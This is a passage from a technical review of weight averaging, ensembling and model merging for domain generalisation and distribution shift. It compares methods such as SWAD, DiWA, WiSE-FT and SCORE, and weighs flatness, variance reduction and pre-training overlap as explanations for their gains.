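Arpit and colleagues found that the choice of which steps to average matters little. They average the weights from step 100 to the current step and use the averaged network to decide when to stop. This running mean needs none of SWAD's three extra settings and scored 66.5%, compared with 64.0% for ordinary training in their experiments. On PACS and TerraIncognita, starting the average soon after fine-tuning began gave the best results. The earliest weights are still close to the pre-trained ones, so some of the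 gain may come from staying near the pre-trained network.

The running mean also helped on familiar domains. When Arpit and colleagues mixed all four domains and tested on new images from the same mixture, averaging raised accuracy from 94.4% to 96.8% on PACS and from 77.1% to 83.6% on OfficeHome. This removed 42% and 28% of the errors, compared with only about 20% and 12% on held-out domains. The two settings use different training data, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that averaging is especially good at removing errors caused by a new domain.

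### Steadier accuracy during training

Accuracy on a held-out domain can swing widely during a training run while validation accuracy hardly moves, so stopping at the step with the best validation accuracy may give a poor model for the new domain. Arpit and colleagues measured this problem by computing Spearman's rank correlation between validation accuracy and held-out accuracy at regular points in each run. The correlation is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and 0 if their orderings are unrelated.

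| Held-out camera site in TerraIncognita | Ordinary weights | Running mean of weights |
|---|---|---|
| L100 | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| L38 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| L43 | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| L46 | 0.03 | 0.52 |

The correlation rose on 19 of the 22 domains in the five datasets and fell on the other three. On one of those three, the photographs in PACS, it went from 0.09 to −0.38, so higher validation accuracy tended to accompany lower accuracy on the held-out domain.

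A running mean changes slowly, which by itself makes high correlations likely. If both accuracies rise steadily throughout training, their rank correlation is 1, whatever features the network uses. The result is still useful for deciding when to stop a run, but not for choosing between runs, because the correlation across separate runs was poor with or without averaging.

The variance explanation predicts the swings, but they would also occur if the network kept changing which spurious cue it relied on.

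### Flat minima

Cha and colleagues explain SWAD's gain by the shape of the loss around the averaged weights. They define a *robust* training loss, the highest loss within a distance $\gamma$ of the weights $\theta$:

$$\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}(\theta)=\max_{\|\Delta\|\le\gamma}\hat{\mathcal E}(\theta+\Delta).$$

Suppose two networks both have a training loss of 0.05. Around the first, the loss rises to at most 0.10 within the distance $\gamma$, and around the second it reaches 0.40. The first lies in a flatter region. Cha and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the loss on a new domain $T$ satisfies

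$$\mathcal E_T(\theta)<\hat{\mathcal E}^{\gamma}(\theta)+\frac1{2I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)+C,\qquad \mathrm{Div}(D_i,T)=2\sup_A|P_{D_i}(A)-P_T(A)|,$$

where $D_1,\dots,D_I$ are the training domains and $C$ is an allowance for having only a finite sample. The divergence compares how probable any set of inputs $A$ is in the two domains. In the example, the bound for the flatter network is 0.30 lower.

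Ramé and colleagues object that the divergence term does not depend on the weights. Flatness lowers the bound by the same 0.30 whether the test data are new photographs or pencil sketches, so the theorem gives no reason to expect flatness to help with the shift itself. The theorem also assumes that one labelling rule holds in every domain, so it does not cover correlation shift.

The bound is also too loose to be informative on this benchmark. If $A$ is the set of images that look like pencil sketches, its probability is near 0 in the other PACS domains and near 1 in the sketch domain. This makes the divergence term about 1, which is already the highest loss the theorem allows. The allowance $C$ is even larger because it grows with the number of weights. For a ResNet-50 with 23 million weights, 10,000 training images and a weight space ten times as wide as $\gamma$, one part of $C$ is about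 73. Loose bounds are common for large networks and do not refute the idea, but the evidence for flatness has to come from experiments.

Cha and colleagues measured flatness by the average rise in loss at random points a fixed distance from the weights. On PACS, SWAD's solutions were the flattest in every comparison, on both the training domains and the held-out one. They also argue that better in-domain learning cannot explain SWAD's held-out gain. CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another, raised in-domain accuracy on PACS by 1.0 point but lowered held-out accuracy by 1.5 points, while SWAD raised both. This comparison rules out one alternative to flatness, but it does not rule out variance reduction.

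Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a more direct test, because it trains for flatness without averaging. It scored 64.5%, only 0.3 points above ordinary training with the longer DomainNet runs. Cha and colleagues found that SWAD reached flatter solutions than SAM on PACS, so flatness could still explain SWAD's advantage. But on the artworks in OfficeHome, Ramé and colleagues found that SAM's solutions were at least about as flat as those of a running mean, and still less accurate.

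Combining SAM with weight averaging should improve accuracy if flatness is the cause. Ramé and colleagues found that a running mean of SAM weights gave a flatter solution than either method alone, but was no more accurate on the artworks than an ordinary running mean. Across the five datasets, SWAD scored 66.9% with ordinary training and 65.5% with SAM. Averaging the models from 20 separate runs gave 67.3% on the artworks with ordinary training and 66.7% with SAM, although SAM had been slightly better for single networks.

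Both groups suggest this is because SAM makes the averaged weights less diverse. Ramé and colleagues confirmed that snapshots from a SAM run disagree less than those from an ordinary run, which favours the variance explanation.

Flatness also depends on how the weights express a function. For example, consider a network that multiplies its input by $w_1w_2$, with loss $(w_1w_2-1)^2$. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical predictions on every domain, but the sum of the loss's curvatures along the two weights is 4 at the first point and about 200 at the second. Networks fine-tuned from the same start may differ little in this respect, so comparing their flatness can still be meaningful, but flatness alone cannot determine accuracy on a new domain.

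### Averaging several runs

Arpit and colleagues then combined the two kinds of averaging in *Ensemble of Averages*, which trains six networks, keeps a running mean of each network's weights, and averages the predictions of the six weight-averaged networks. Diverse Weight Averaging (DiWA) instead averages the weights across 20 or 60 runs. The table gives each method's mean accuracy on the five datasets with a ResNet-50, along with the accuracy of ordinary training in the same study.

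| Study | Method | Runs combined | Score (%) | Ordinary training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cha and colleagues | SWAD | 1 | 66.9 | 64.2 |
| Arpit and colleagues | Running mean of weights | 1 | 66.5 | 64.0 |
| Arpit and colleagues | Prediction ensemble | 6 | 66.8 | 64.0 |
| Arpit and colleagues | Ensemble of Averages | 6 | 68.0 | 64.0 |
| Ramé and colleagues | Running mean of weights | 1 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
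| Ramé and colleagues | Prediction ensemble | 20 | 67.2 | 65.6 |
| Ramé and colleagues | DiWA | 20 | 67.6 | 65.6 |
| Ramé and colleagues | DiWA | 60 | 68.0 | 65.6 |

The six-network prediction ensemble did about as well as SWAD, and flatness cannot explain its gain.

Ensemble of Averages and the largest DiWA average both reached 68.0%, but from different baselines. In the table's DiWA runs, all networks started with the same final layer, which Ramé and colleagues had first trained with the rest of the network fixed. This step alone raised the score of ordinary training from 64.6% to 65.6%. Without it, the 60-network average scored 67.1%, barely more than SWAD.

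More runs bring diminishing returns. In the DiWA study, a running mean of the weights from one run gained 1.5 points over ordinary training, and averaging across 60 runs added only 0.9 more. Bad runs can also lower the accuracy of a weight average. On TerraIncognita, without the shared final layer, the plain weight average of 20 networks scored 48.9%, while their prediction ensemble scored 51.0%. Leaving out the runs that lowered validation accuracy raised the weight average to 50.5%.

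Better pre-training increased the gain. Arpit and colleagues repeated their experiments with a ResNeXt-50, which is about the same size as the ResNet-50 but was pre-trained on a billion images, and with the larger RegNetY-16GF, pre-trained on 3.6 billion. Ensemble of Averages raised accuracy from 67.7% to 72.7% with the ResNeXt-50 and from 70.6% to 76.6% with the RegNetY. It cut ordinary training's error rate by about 11% with the ResNet-50, 15% with the ResNeXt-50 and 20% with the RegNetY. With the RegNetY, the running mean from a single run reached 75.6%, so most of the gain did not require several runs.

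### Similar scores from different methods

By 2025 the gap between averaging and ordinary training had narrowed in at least one comparison. *High-Rate Mixout* reports 67.8% for ordinary training with a ResNet-50, nearly as high as the best averages in the table above. With 18 networks, a prediction ensemble scored 68.8% and DiWA 69.0%, so averaging scored about one point higher than ordinary training.

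High-rate Mixout, the paper's own method, scored 69.1% from a single run and used 27% less training computation than ordinary training. At each step, it resets a random 80% of the network's convolutional filters to their pre-trained values and trains the rest. With a small vision transformer, where it resets 90% of the weights, it scored 66.3%, above ordinary training (65.4%) but below the two averages (67.0% and 67.1%).

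High-rate Mixout's ResNet-50 result depends heavily on one dataset. On TerraIncognita, it scored 58.4%, compared with 52.6% for ordinary training and 55.7% for DiWA. On the other four datasets taken together, High-rate Mixout beat ordinary training by only 0.2 points, while DiWA beat it by 0.7 and the prediction ensemble by 0.9. The overall scores of 69.0% and 69.1% therefore reflect quite different gains across datasets.

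The reason for Mixout's gain is unclear. *High-Rate Mixout* argues that the final network approximates an ensemble of all the partly reset networks that occur in training. If that fully explained the gain, averaging the predictions of many such networks should be at least as accurate as using the final network alone. But on the artworks in OfficeHome, averaging the predictions of 100 of them was still about one percentage point less accurate. Staying close to the pre-trained weights may matter more than imitating an ensemble.

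A network could score higher because it makes fewer random errors, relies less on each background cue, or has kept more of what it learned in pre-training, and the score alone does not distinguish these causes. The five datasets also mainly have diversity shift, where averaging should help under all the main explanations. The benchmark therefore contains few cases that could be used to tell the explanations apart.

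If weight averaging filters out unreliable features, it should beat a prediction ensemble of the same networks on new domains. In the DiWA study, with the shared final layer, the weight average of 20 networks was 0.4 points better than the ensemble, but it was 0.3 points worse without that layer. In the Mixout comparison, the weight average was 0.2 points better. Such small differences, in both directions, do not support a strong filtering effect, but they do not rule out a weak one, since the ensemble and the weight average can gain on different images.

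A test that alters a known cue is more informative. Cha and colleagues applied SWAD to a network trained on ImageNet and tested it on the Backgrounds Challenge, which puts objects on misleading backgrounds. Accuracy rose from 8.7% to 11.8%. SWAD made the network either slightly less dependent on the background or slightly better at recognising the object despite it, but the network still misclassified most of the images.

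### Averaging with an invariance penalty

If averaging already made representations domain-invariant, adding a penalty that trains for invariance should help little. Cha and colleagues combined SWAD with CORAL, which matches the mean and covariance of the features across training domains. CORAL alone scored 64.5%, SWAD 66.9% and the combination 67.3%. CORAL therefore added 1.2 points to the published score for ordinary training, but only 0.4 to SWAD's score.

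The smaller benefit could mean that averaging and CORAL have partly the same effect. It could just as well reflect the different lengths of training on DomainNet, which make SWAD look more effective than it is. Across datasets, the change in accuracy from adding CORAL to SWAD ranged from −0.2 points on VLCS to +1.0 on TerraIncognita.

Ramé and colleagues tried the same penalty on the OfficeHome artworks:

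| Training method | Single network (%) | Running mean, one run (%) | DiWA, 20 runs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 62.9 | 65.0 | 67.3 |
| CORAL | 64.4 | 64.4 | 67.7 |

A running mean gained nothing when the network was trained with CORAL, but averaging 20 separate runs gained 3.3 points. Networks trained to match feature distributions across domains evidently still make different mistakes, which averaging can cancel. None of these experiments measured whether the averaged network's features were more alike across domains. CORAL also targets the distribution of the features, not their relation to the label, so the results provide little evidence about invariance as Arjovsky and colleagues define it.

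### Merging models from different domains

The methods so far train every network on all the training domains together. In *Bridging Domains through Subspace-Aware Model Merging*, Chaves, Zhou and colleagues (2026) instead fine-tuned a separate copy of CLIP on each domain. They merged the copies for all domains but one and tested the result on the domain left out, without using any further data. The copies differ because they were trained on different domains, so a feature that is useful in only one domain may appear in only one copy.

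Chaves and colleagues first compared how fine-tuning changes the weights. Copies trained on different domains of DomainNet changed in much more similar directions than copies trained on unrelated tasks. They argue that this overlap causes conflicts, because a domain with large changes can dominate the shared directions.

Their method, SCORE, works layer by layer:

1. It subtracts the pre-trained weights from each copy's weights, which leaves one matrix of changes per domain.
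2. It finds the strongest input and output directions in each matrix and combines them into a common set of perpendicular directions.
3. It rewrites each matrix in terms of these directions. A diagonal entry then gives the strength of the change along one matched pair of directions, and the other entries link directions from different pairs.
4. It keeps all the diagonal entries, sets unusually large or small values among the others to zero, adds up the matrices and returns the result to the original coordinates.

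Chaves and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP on eight datasets, including four of the five above and two medical ones. SCORE averaged 65.7%, 70.0% and 73.0% across the three sizes, 1.1 to 1.9 points higher than a prediction ensemble of the same copies.

That lead is specific to SCORE. With the smallest CLIP, the ensemble scored 64.6%, and six of the seven other merging methods scored between 60.4% and 65.0%. The seventh, task arithmetic, scored only 42.5%. It adds up the weight changes from all the training domains, so with three domains it moves three times as far from the pre-trained weights as averaging the changes would. The main comparison does not include a plain weight average, so it doesn't show whether one would also have beaten the ensemble.

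SCORE may not work by keeping what the domains share, although its design might suggest that. Chaves and colleagues call the diagonal entries "agreement" and the off-diagonal entries "conflict". Keeping only the diagonal lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 2.6 points, so some of the off-diagonal changes help on new domains, but the experiment doesn't show whether they encode invariant features. A large diagonal entry in the sum isn't evidence that a feature is useful in all domains either, because it can come from a single domain.

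### Test domains that pre-training may have covered

CLIP complicates the whole comparison because it can classify images accurately without any fine-tuning, by matching them to class names. In tests by Chaves and colleagues, the smallest and largest versions scored 94.9% and 98.4% on PACS this way. The best ResNet-50 average in the DiWA study scored 89.0% after training on three of the four PACS domains. Merging fine-tuned copies of CLIP with SCORE raised its accuracy by only 0.8 and 0.2 points.

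CLIP's pre-training images may well include many sketches, cartoons and paintings, and possibly some of the test images themselves. If so, a held-out domain is unseen only during fine-tuning. Such overlap would produce high accuracy without fine-tuning, but high accuracy does not prove overlap, because a model trained on varied images might also generalise to a style absent from its training data. Chaves and colleagues did not test for overlap, which would require searching the pre-training data for similar images or pre-training again without them.

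The concern also applies to models other than CLIP. ImageNet consists largely of photographs. In the original DomainBed study, ordinary training scored 97.8% on PACS when photographs were the held-out domain, compared with 78.0% for cartoons and 79.1% for sketches. The larger networks used by Arpit and colleagues were pretrained on billions of images, which could cover still more of the test styles.

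Two averages that start from the same pre-trained network can still be compared fairly when the pre-training data overlaps with the test domain, but the overlap changes what a gain might mean. If the network learned to recognise sketched elephants during pre-training, fine-tuning on photographs may partly erase that ability, and averaging may help by limiting the damage. The gain would then come from preserving what the network learned about the test domain in pre-training, not from finding features in the training domains that carry over to it.

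Datasets on which CLIP starts badly are more informative. On TerraIncognita, the smallest version of CLIP scored 22.7% without fine-tuning. Using SCORE to merge copies fine-tuned only on other camera sites raised the score to 46.9%, while copies fine-tuned on the test site itself reached 82.2%. Fine-tuning on other sites clearly taught the model something that carries over to a new one. Much of that may be how animals look in camera-trap photographs, which any single copy could also have learned, so the increase does not measure what merging contributed.

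## Pre-trained models under natural distribution shift

Averaging is also useful for broadly pre-trained models such as CLIP. Fine-tuning CLIP on one dataset improves its accuracy there but often lowers it on other data. Averaging the fine-tuned weights with the original ones can reverse that drop, and sometimes produces a model that outperforms both the original and the fine-tuned one.

### Interpolating between CLIP and its fine-tuned version

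Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) introduced this method as WiSE-FT in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*. They recommend averaging the pre-trained and fine-tuned weights equally ($\alpha=0.5$) if nothing is known about the new domain. The method needs a network that can do the task before fine-tuning, as CLIP can.

They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five variants of that dataset. The variants represent *natural* distribution shifts, which come from differences in style, setting or collection method and not from digitally altering the images. Lin and colleagues reprint the accuracies for a mid-sized CLIP:

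| Test set | Content | Pre-trained (%) | Fine-tuned (%) | Interpolated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Photographs | 68.3 | 81.3 | 81.7 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Re-collected ImageNet test set | 61.9 | 70.9 | 72.8 |
| ImageNet-R | Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 77.6 | 65.6 | 78.7 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 49.8 | 36.7 | 52.2 |
| ImageNet Sketch | Sketches | 48.2 | 46.3 | 53.9 |
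| ObjectNet | Objects in clutter and at unusual angles | 53.0 | 49.6 | 57.3 |
| Mean of the five variants | | 58.1 | 53.8 | 63.0 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on ImageNet-V2, the variant most like the training data, and lowered it on the other four. The interpolated network beat both the pre-trained and fine-tuned networks on every test set, with margins over the better of the two ranging from 0.4 points on ImageNet to 5.7 on sketches. With a larger CLIP model, mean accuracy over the variants was 73.4% before fine-tuning, 68.6% after fine-tuning and 76.9% with interpolation.

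Interpolation also makes the choice of training settings less important. In one comparison, two learning rates gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, while accuracy on the variants differed by as much as 8 points. A developer with only ImageNet data could not have seen the larger difference. Among the alternatives Wortsman and colleagues tried, only a running average of the weights during fine-tuning did about as well as the best interpolations.

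The two networks still have to be close enough to average. *Masked Images Are Counterfactual Samples for Robust Fine-tuning* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP in a different way, and interpolation might not then raise accuracy on ImageNet and its variants at the same time. The paper suggests that this fine-tuning moved the weights out of the low-loss region around the pre-trained ones.

### How the two parents complement each other

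Wortsman and colleagues also tried fine-tuning only the final layer, which makes averaging weights equivalent to averaging scores. With the larger CLIP, mean accuracy over the variants was 73.4% for the pre-trained network, 72.6% for the fine-tuned one and 75.9% for the averaged model. Averaging can therefore outperform both networks without any effect specific to weight averaging, such as a flatter region of the loss or stronger suppression of features that only one network learned.

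In this case, the averaged network tended to agree with whichever of the two original networks was more likely to be right. Wortsman and colleagues measured confidence by the gap between a network's highest and second-highest scores. The fine-tuned network was more confident on ImageNet, and the pre-trained one was more confident under distribution shift. When the two disagreed, the averaged network's prediction matched the pre-trained network's more often than the fine-tuned network's on every variant except ImageNet-V2, or four of the five.

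This helpful pattern does not usually appear when ordinary training runs are averaged. Two final layers trained on the same ImageNet data are almost identical, so neither adds anything to the other. CLIP and its fine-tuned version differ because they were trained on different data.

### Images that both parents get wrong

The simplest explanation for WiSE-FT's success, that one of the two networks it interpolates corrects the other's errors, appears incomplete. Lin and colleagues sorted the images in each test set into eight groups, according to whether the pre-trained, fine-tuned and interpolated networks classified them correctly. The interpolated network was right on many images that both of the other networks got wrong. This group was much larger, especially on the variants, than the group that only the interpolated network got wrong, which made up about 0.5% of every dataset.

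The interpolated network's gain over the better parent is the sum of two parts. The first is the number of images it gets right that both parents get wrong, minus the number it gets wrong that both parents get right. The second is the difference between its score and the better parent's on images that exactly one parent gets right. For example, suppose that in a set of 1,000 images the interpolated network corrects 40 shared mistakes and gets 5 images wrong that both parents get right, for a net gain of 35. If the better parent gets 120 right on the images where only one parent is right, and the interpolated network gets 110, the second part is a loss of 10. The total gain is then 25 images, or 2.5 percentage points.

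On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, the second part was indeed negative, so the net gain from images on which the parents were both right or both wrong was larger than the whole improvement (1.1 points for ImageNet-R and 2.4 for ImageNet-A in the table). That net gain is what remains after subtracting the 0.5% of images that both parents got right and the interpolated network got wrong. The interpolated network must therefore have been right where both parents were wrong on more than about 1.6% of ImageNet-R images and 2.9% of ImageNet-A images.

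These corrections show that interpolation does more than pick one parent's answer for each image. They also suggest that both parents often ranked the right class highly, because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and an arbitrary change to a wrong answer would usually produce another wrong answer.

It is harder to tell why the parent models were wrong. They may have relied on different spurious features, as Lin and colleagues propose, or made unrelated errors in judging the same features. Lin and colleagues try to allow for chance by subtracting the cases that the parents classified correctly but the averaged model did not. This probably subtracts too little, because networks tend to be confident when they are correct, so a small disturbance rarely changes those answers, while many wrong answers are close calls that the same disturbance could easily correct.

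They also compared averaging weights with averaging predictions. Averaging the weights of CLIP and its fine-tuned version worked better than averaging their predictions on the ImageNet variants, but no better on four datasets of scenes, cars, textures and food. Their theory predicts this, because weight averaging emphasizes features that both networks learned, and fine-tuning on ImageNet should teach few useful features for distinguishing cars or dishes. But the datasets differ in many other ways, and they did not measure which features the networks shared.

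### Overconfidence and balanced averaging

Lin and colleagues found that CLIP with all its layers fine-tuned was badly overconfident on new domains. On ImageNet-A, it assigned its predicted class an average probability of over 70% but was right only 37% of the time. In an average with the pre-trained model, such a model's prediction can override the pre-trained model's even when it is wrong, which is why the average did poorly on some images where the two models disagreed.

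Their theory models overconfidence as a scaling of the weights. Multiplying the weights of both layers in their two-layer classifier by $\lambda$ multiplies its scores by $\lambda^2$. With $\lambda=\sqrt5$, scores of 2, 1 and 1 become 10, 5 and 5. The chosen class stays the same, but its probability rises from 0.58 to 0.99. In their example of two members with five features each, they prove that the average loses at least 3.4 percentage points of accuracy if spurious features break with probability 0.9 and one member's weights are more than $\sqrt5$ times too large.

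The proposed remedy, *balanced averaging* (BANG), discourages overconfidence during fine-tuning and then averages the weights as before. One way to discourage overconfidence is label smoothing, which trains the network to give the labelled class a probability somewhat below 1. Another is Mixup, which blends the labels along with the images.

| Fine-tuning method | Fine-tuned network, mean of variants (%) | Averaged with pre-trained CLIP (%) |
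|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 53.8 | 63.0 |
| Colour augmentation | 54.2 | 63.4 |
| Label smoothing | 54.3 | 63.9 |
| Mixup | 56.8 | 64.7 |
| Mixup and label smoothing | 56.6 | 64.9 |

Mixup also improves the fine-tuned network itself, so better calibration may not be the reason for the higher average. Lin and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by keeping the ordinary fine-tuned network and reducing its influence. Reducing it in the final layer alone left the average at 63.0%, while reducing it in every layer raised the average to 64.1%, more than half of the way to the 64.9% reached with Mixup.

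This control has two weaknesses. Reducing the fine-tuned network's share in every layer is the same as choosing a smaller $\alpha$ in WiSE-FT, so it also moves the result closer to the pre-trained weights. Lin and colleagues also picked the best share for each variant separately, which requires labelled images from the new domain. The experiment shows that equal shares were not the best choice, but it does not show that confidence was the reason.

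Other comparisons give somewhat better support for calibration. Label smoothing and colour augmentation produced almost equally accurate fine-tuned networks, but the averaged model was half a point more accurate with label smoothing, and colour augmentation did not reduce overconfidence. Lin and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP with many combinations of learning rate, schedule and training length, and plotted the averaged model's accuracy on the variants against the fine-tuned network's. Balanced averaging lay above this curve, so it did better than the fine-tuned network's accuracy would predict.

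### Effective robustness

A network can do better on a new domain simply because it is better at the task. For networks trained on the same data, in-domain accuracy often predicts out-of-domain accuracy closely. *Effective robustness* is whatever accuracy remains after subtracting that prediction:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{new}}(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{Acc}_{\mathrm{in}}(f)\big).$$

The function $\beta$ is a trend fitted to ordinary networks trained only on the original dataset. If such networks typically score 50% on sketches when they score 80% on photographs, a network that scores 80% on photographs and 58% on sketches has an effective robustness of 8 points. A network that improves from 80% to 85% on photographs, and improves on sketches only as much as the trend predicts, has no effective robustness, even though its accuracy rose on both.

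CLIP without fine-tuning was the first model to show substantial effective robustness consistently across the ImageNet variants. Fine-tuning removes part of this robustness, and WiSE-FT restores much of what is lost. In the first table above, the fine-tuned and interpolated networks differ by 0.4 points on ImageNet and by 9.2 points on the variants, a gap too large to be explained by better in-domain accuracy.

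Ordinary ensembles show no such effect. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared them with single networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. They used 137 existing networks for CIFAR-10 and 78 for ImageNet, and built ensembles of four networks that differed only in random initialization and data order. The new test data included ImageNet-V2, artificially corrupted images, and CINIC-10, which has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but takes its images from ImageNet.

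The ensembles were more accurate than their members on the new data, but only by as much as their higher in-domain accuracy predicted. The coefficients of separate trend lines for ensembles and single networks differed by at most 1%. The result also held for two measures that take probabilities into account, and for ensembles that mixed different architectures.

This is a problem for any claim that averaging runs especially helps on new domains. In Lin and colleagues' theory, members are almost perfect in-domain whichever features they use, so averaging can improve performance on a new domain without improving it in-domain. That would be effective robustness, which appears in their experiments on images with 32 coloured patches but not in the ensembles of Abe and colleagues. One possible reason is that re-collected or blurred photographs keep most spurious cues intact. A change from photographs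 to sketches might give a different result.

### Ensembles compared with one larger network

Abe and colleagues also asked whether a single, larger network could provide the same benefits. They compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one wider network of similar depth. Both had a squared error of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, the re-collected version. For each image, they then measured how much the ensemble and the wider network improved on a single ResNet-18. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on the original test images and 0.76 on the new ones, about as high as one would expect between two equally good ensembles.

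The wider network helped on largely the same images as the ensemble, without averaging separate runs. So for these shifts, there is no sign that averaging keeps reliable features that a better single network would miss. Ensembles are still a convenient way to improve accuracy, and it is not always easy to train one network that matches an ensemble.

Their measurements of disagreement also qualify the variance explanation. They define a prediction's uncertainty as $U=1-\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. An ensemble's uncertainty is then the mean uncertainty of its members plus the variance of their predictions. For example, if there are two classes and two members give the first class probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, their uncertainties are 0.18 and 0.50, which average 0.34. The average prediction of 0.7 has an uncertainty of 0.42, and the extra 0.08 is the variance.

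Ensemble members disagreed more on new data, as the variance explanation predicts. But among images on which individual networks were equally uncertain, disagreement was nearly the same in-domain and out-of-domain. Overall disagreement was higher because the new datasets contained more images on which individual networks were uncertain. Averaging may therefore help on unfamiliar images for the same reason it helps on difficult familiar ones.

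### Averages with and without the pre-trained weights

WiSE-FT differs from an ordinary ensemble in two ways. It averages weights, and one of its members is a broad pre-trained model. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (Buades and Lisani, 2026) includes a comparison that helps separate these two differences. It starts from a small CLIP model and two versions of it fine-tuned on ImageNet. One baseline averages the weights of the two fine-tuned networks. Another, Model Stock, also uses the pre-trained weights and sets how far to move back towards them in each layer.

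| Network | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-A (%) | ImageNet-R (%) | ImageNet Sketch (%) | Mean of the three variants (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained CLIP | 63.3 | 31.8 | 67.7 | 42.2 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuned, run 1 | 78.2 | 23.8 | 58.7 | 41.4 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuned, run 2 | 78.4 | 25.0 | 59.2 | 41.4 | 41.9 |
| Average of the two runs | 79.0 | 26.0 | 61.3 | 43.5 | 43.6 |
| Model Stock | 79.7 | 32.4 | 67.1 | 47.1 | 48.9 |

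Averaging the two runs gained 1.7 points on the variants over the better run. Averaging generally gives this kind of gain, with or without a broad parent. Moving the average back towards the pre-trained weights added another 5.3 points. Without that step, the average was still 3.6 points below the original CLIP model, although it beat CLIP on sketches.

The larger gain depends on starting from a pre-trained model with abilities that fine-tuning would otherwise damage. Interpolation can help even when that model performs poorly on the new task. CLIP scored below 30% on satellite and wildlife images without fine-tuning, yet Wortsman and colleagues found that interpolation improved on the fine-tuned network by 3.5 and 6.2 points under distribution shift. Interpolation also helped a network pre-trained on 300 million labelled images rather than on text, gaining 2.2 points over fine-tuning alone.

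Buades and Lisani's method searches among such averages and keeps those that do best on a validation set. It improves most when that set contains labelled images from a variant, but then the variant is no longer unseen. Guided only by ImageNet images, the search reached 47.5% on the three variants, less than Model Stock.

### Merging models from different tasks

Much recent work merges networks fine-tuned for different tasks, such as reading digits and recognising traffic signs. These networks have less in common than those from repeated runs on ImageNet. *RegMean++* (Nguyen, Dang and colleagues, 2025) reports a mean accuracy of 90.3% for eight versions of CLIP, each fine-tuned for its own task. A plain average of their weights lost much of what each had learned, scoring 66.3% on the same tasks.

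Better merging rules lose less performance. RegMean sets each merged layer so that its outputs stay close to those of the corresponding layers in the separate networks. RegMean++ also accounts for the fact that the earlier layers have been merged, and it reached 84.4%. Nguyen and colleagues also merged specialist models for six of the eight tasks and tested the result on the other two, where RegMean++ again improved on RegMean.

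Beating another merging rule does not mean beating the pre-trained network, however. In *Merging Smarter, Generalizing Better*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that merged networks usually do worse on unseen tasks than the pre-trained network they came from. Merging networks trained for the same task on different domains is more promising. In experiments by Chaves and colleagues, most merging methods beat pre-trained CLIP on the domain left out. Networks trained on photographs and paintings of the same objects have learned something relevant to sketches of them, whereas a network trained on traffic signs may have learned little that helps classify textures.

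Zhang and colleagues address this by resetting some layers to their pre-trained values. For each layer, they measure how much each network's change from the pre-trained weights differs from the average change. If the change is similar for all tasks, they treat it as redundant and remove it. They report that this improves accuracy on unseen tasks while preserving it on the original ones.

This nearly reverses the idea that changes shared by all members are the ones worth keeping. Both could be right, because repeated runs on one task may share what that task requires, while specialists for different tasks may share only side effects of fine-tuning. Removing any change also brings the network closer to its pre-trained state, which could explain part of the benefit whichever layers the method selects.

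*$\chi_0$* (2026) uses a similar method for robots, merging control policies trained on a limited number of expert demonstrations. The method chooses each policy's weight by testing the merged policy on recordings of a robot recovering from situations outside those demonstrations. Validation data from familiar situations might not identify the combination that works best in unfamiliar ones.

*A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) cites several studies in which merging helped a fine-tuned model retain its base model's knowledge. It also cites earlier work in which weight averaging improved performance on new distributions. Nguyen and colleagues tested merged versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 on mathematics, coding, safety, instruction following and several languages, but these tests mainly show how well one model can combine separate skills.

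The reward models in *WARM* are a more direct test on new data, and the gains there were small. Every model in the average was a fine-tuned reward model. A language model cannot score summaries this way until it is trained to, so *WARM* had no working pre-trained reward model to include in the average, as WiSE-FT includes CLIP.

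## Direct measurements of what the representations encode

Accuracy is only indirect evidence of whether averaging preserves invariant features in a network's internal encoding. To examine the encoding directly, researchers usually freeze the network, take the outputs of its last hidden layer as its features, and test what a simple classifier can extract from them.

### Ways of measuring invariance

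The main measurements correspond to different senses of "invariant":

| Measurement | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of a classifier that predicts the domain from the features | Whether features have the same distribution in every domain |
| Distance between two domains' feature distributions | The same |
| Change in the best label classifier between domains | Whether one classifier is best in every domain, as Arjovsky and colleagues require |
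| Similarity between the features of separate runs | Run-invariance |

A *probe* is a classifier that predicts the domain from a model's features. With three equally common domains, guessing is right a third of the time, so a probe with 93% accuracy shows that the features contain information about the domain. But if the domains differ in their mix of classes, a probe can succeed just by recognising the classes. Comparing only images of the same class avoids this.

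The type of probe also matters, because a linear probe can miss domain differences that a nonlinear one would detect. Suppose a feature is normally distributed with a mean of zero in two domains, but its standard deviation is ten times larger in one. Logistic regression, which is linear, would predict the domain little better than chance, while a rule based on the feature's absolute value would be right about 90% of the time. Averaging models can create this kind of difference, because their features partly cancel in a domain where they conflict but not in one where they agree.

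Researchers can measure the distance between the feature distributions of two domains without a probe. Besides the maximum mean discrepancy, they use the *energy distance*, which compares the gaps between points in different domains with the gaps within each domain, and *optimal transport*, which measures the least movement needed to turn one set of features into the other. These distances depend on the scale of the features. Shrinking all the features to a tenth of their size also shrinks the energy distance to a tenth, although the features still contain just as much information about the domain.

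To test whether the best classifier changes across domains, an experimenter can train a separate label classifier on the features from each domain, and one more on the features from all domains together. If the shared classifier is nearly as accurate in each domain as the classifier trained on that domain alone, the features roughly satisfy the condition behind invariant risk minimisation. This test is weaker than the condition itself, because two domains can have the same decision boundary and still differ in how likely each label is given the features.

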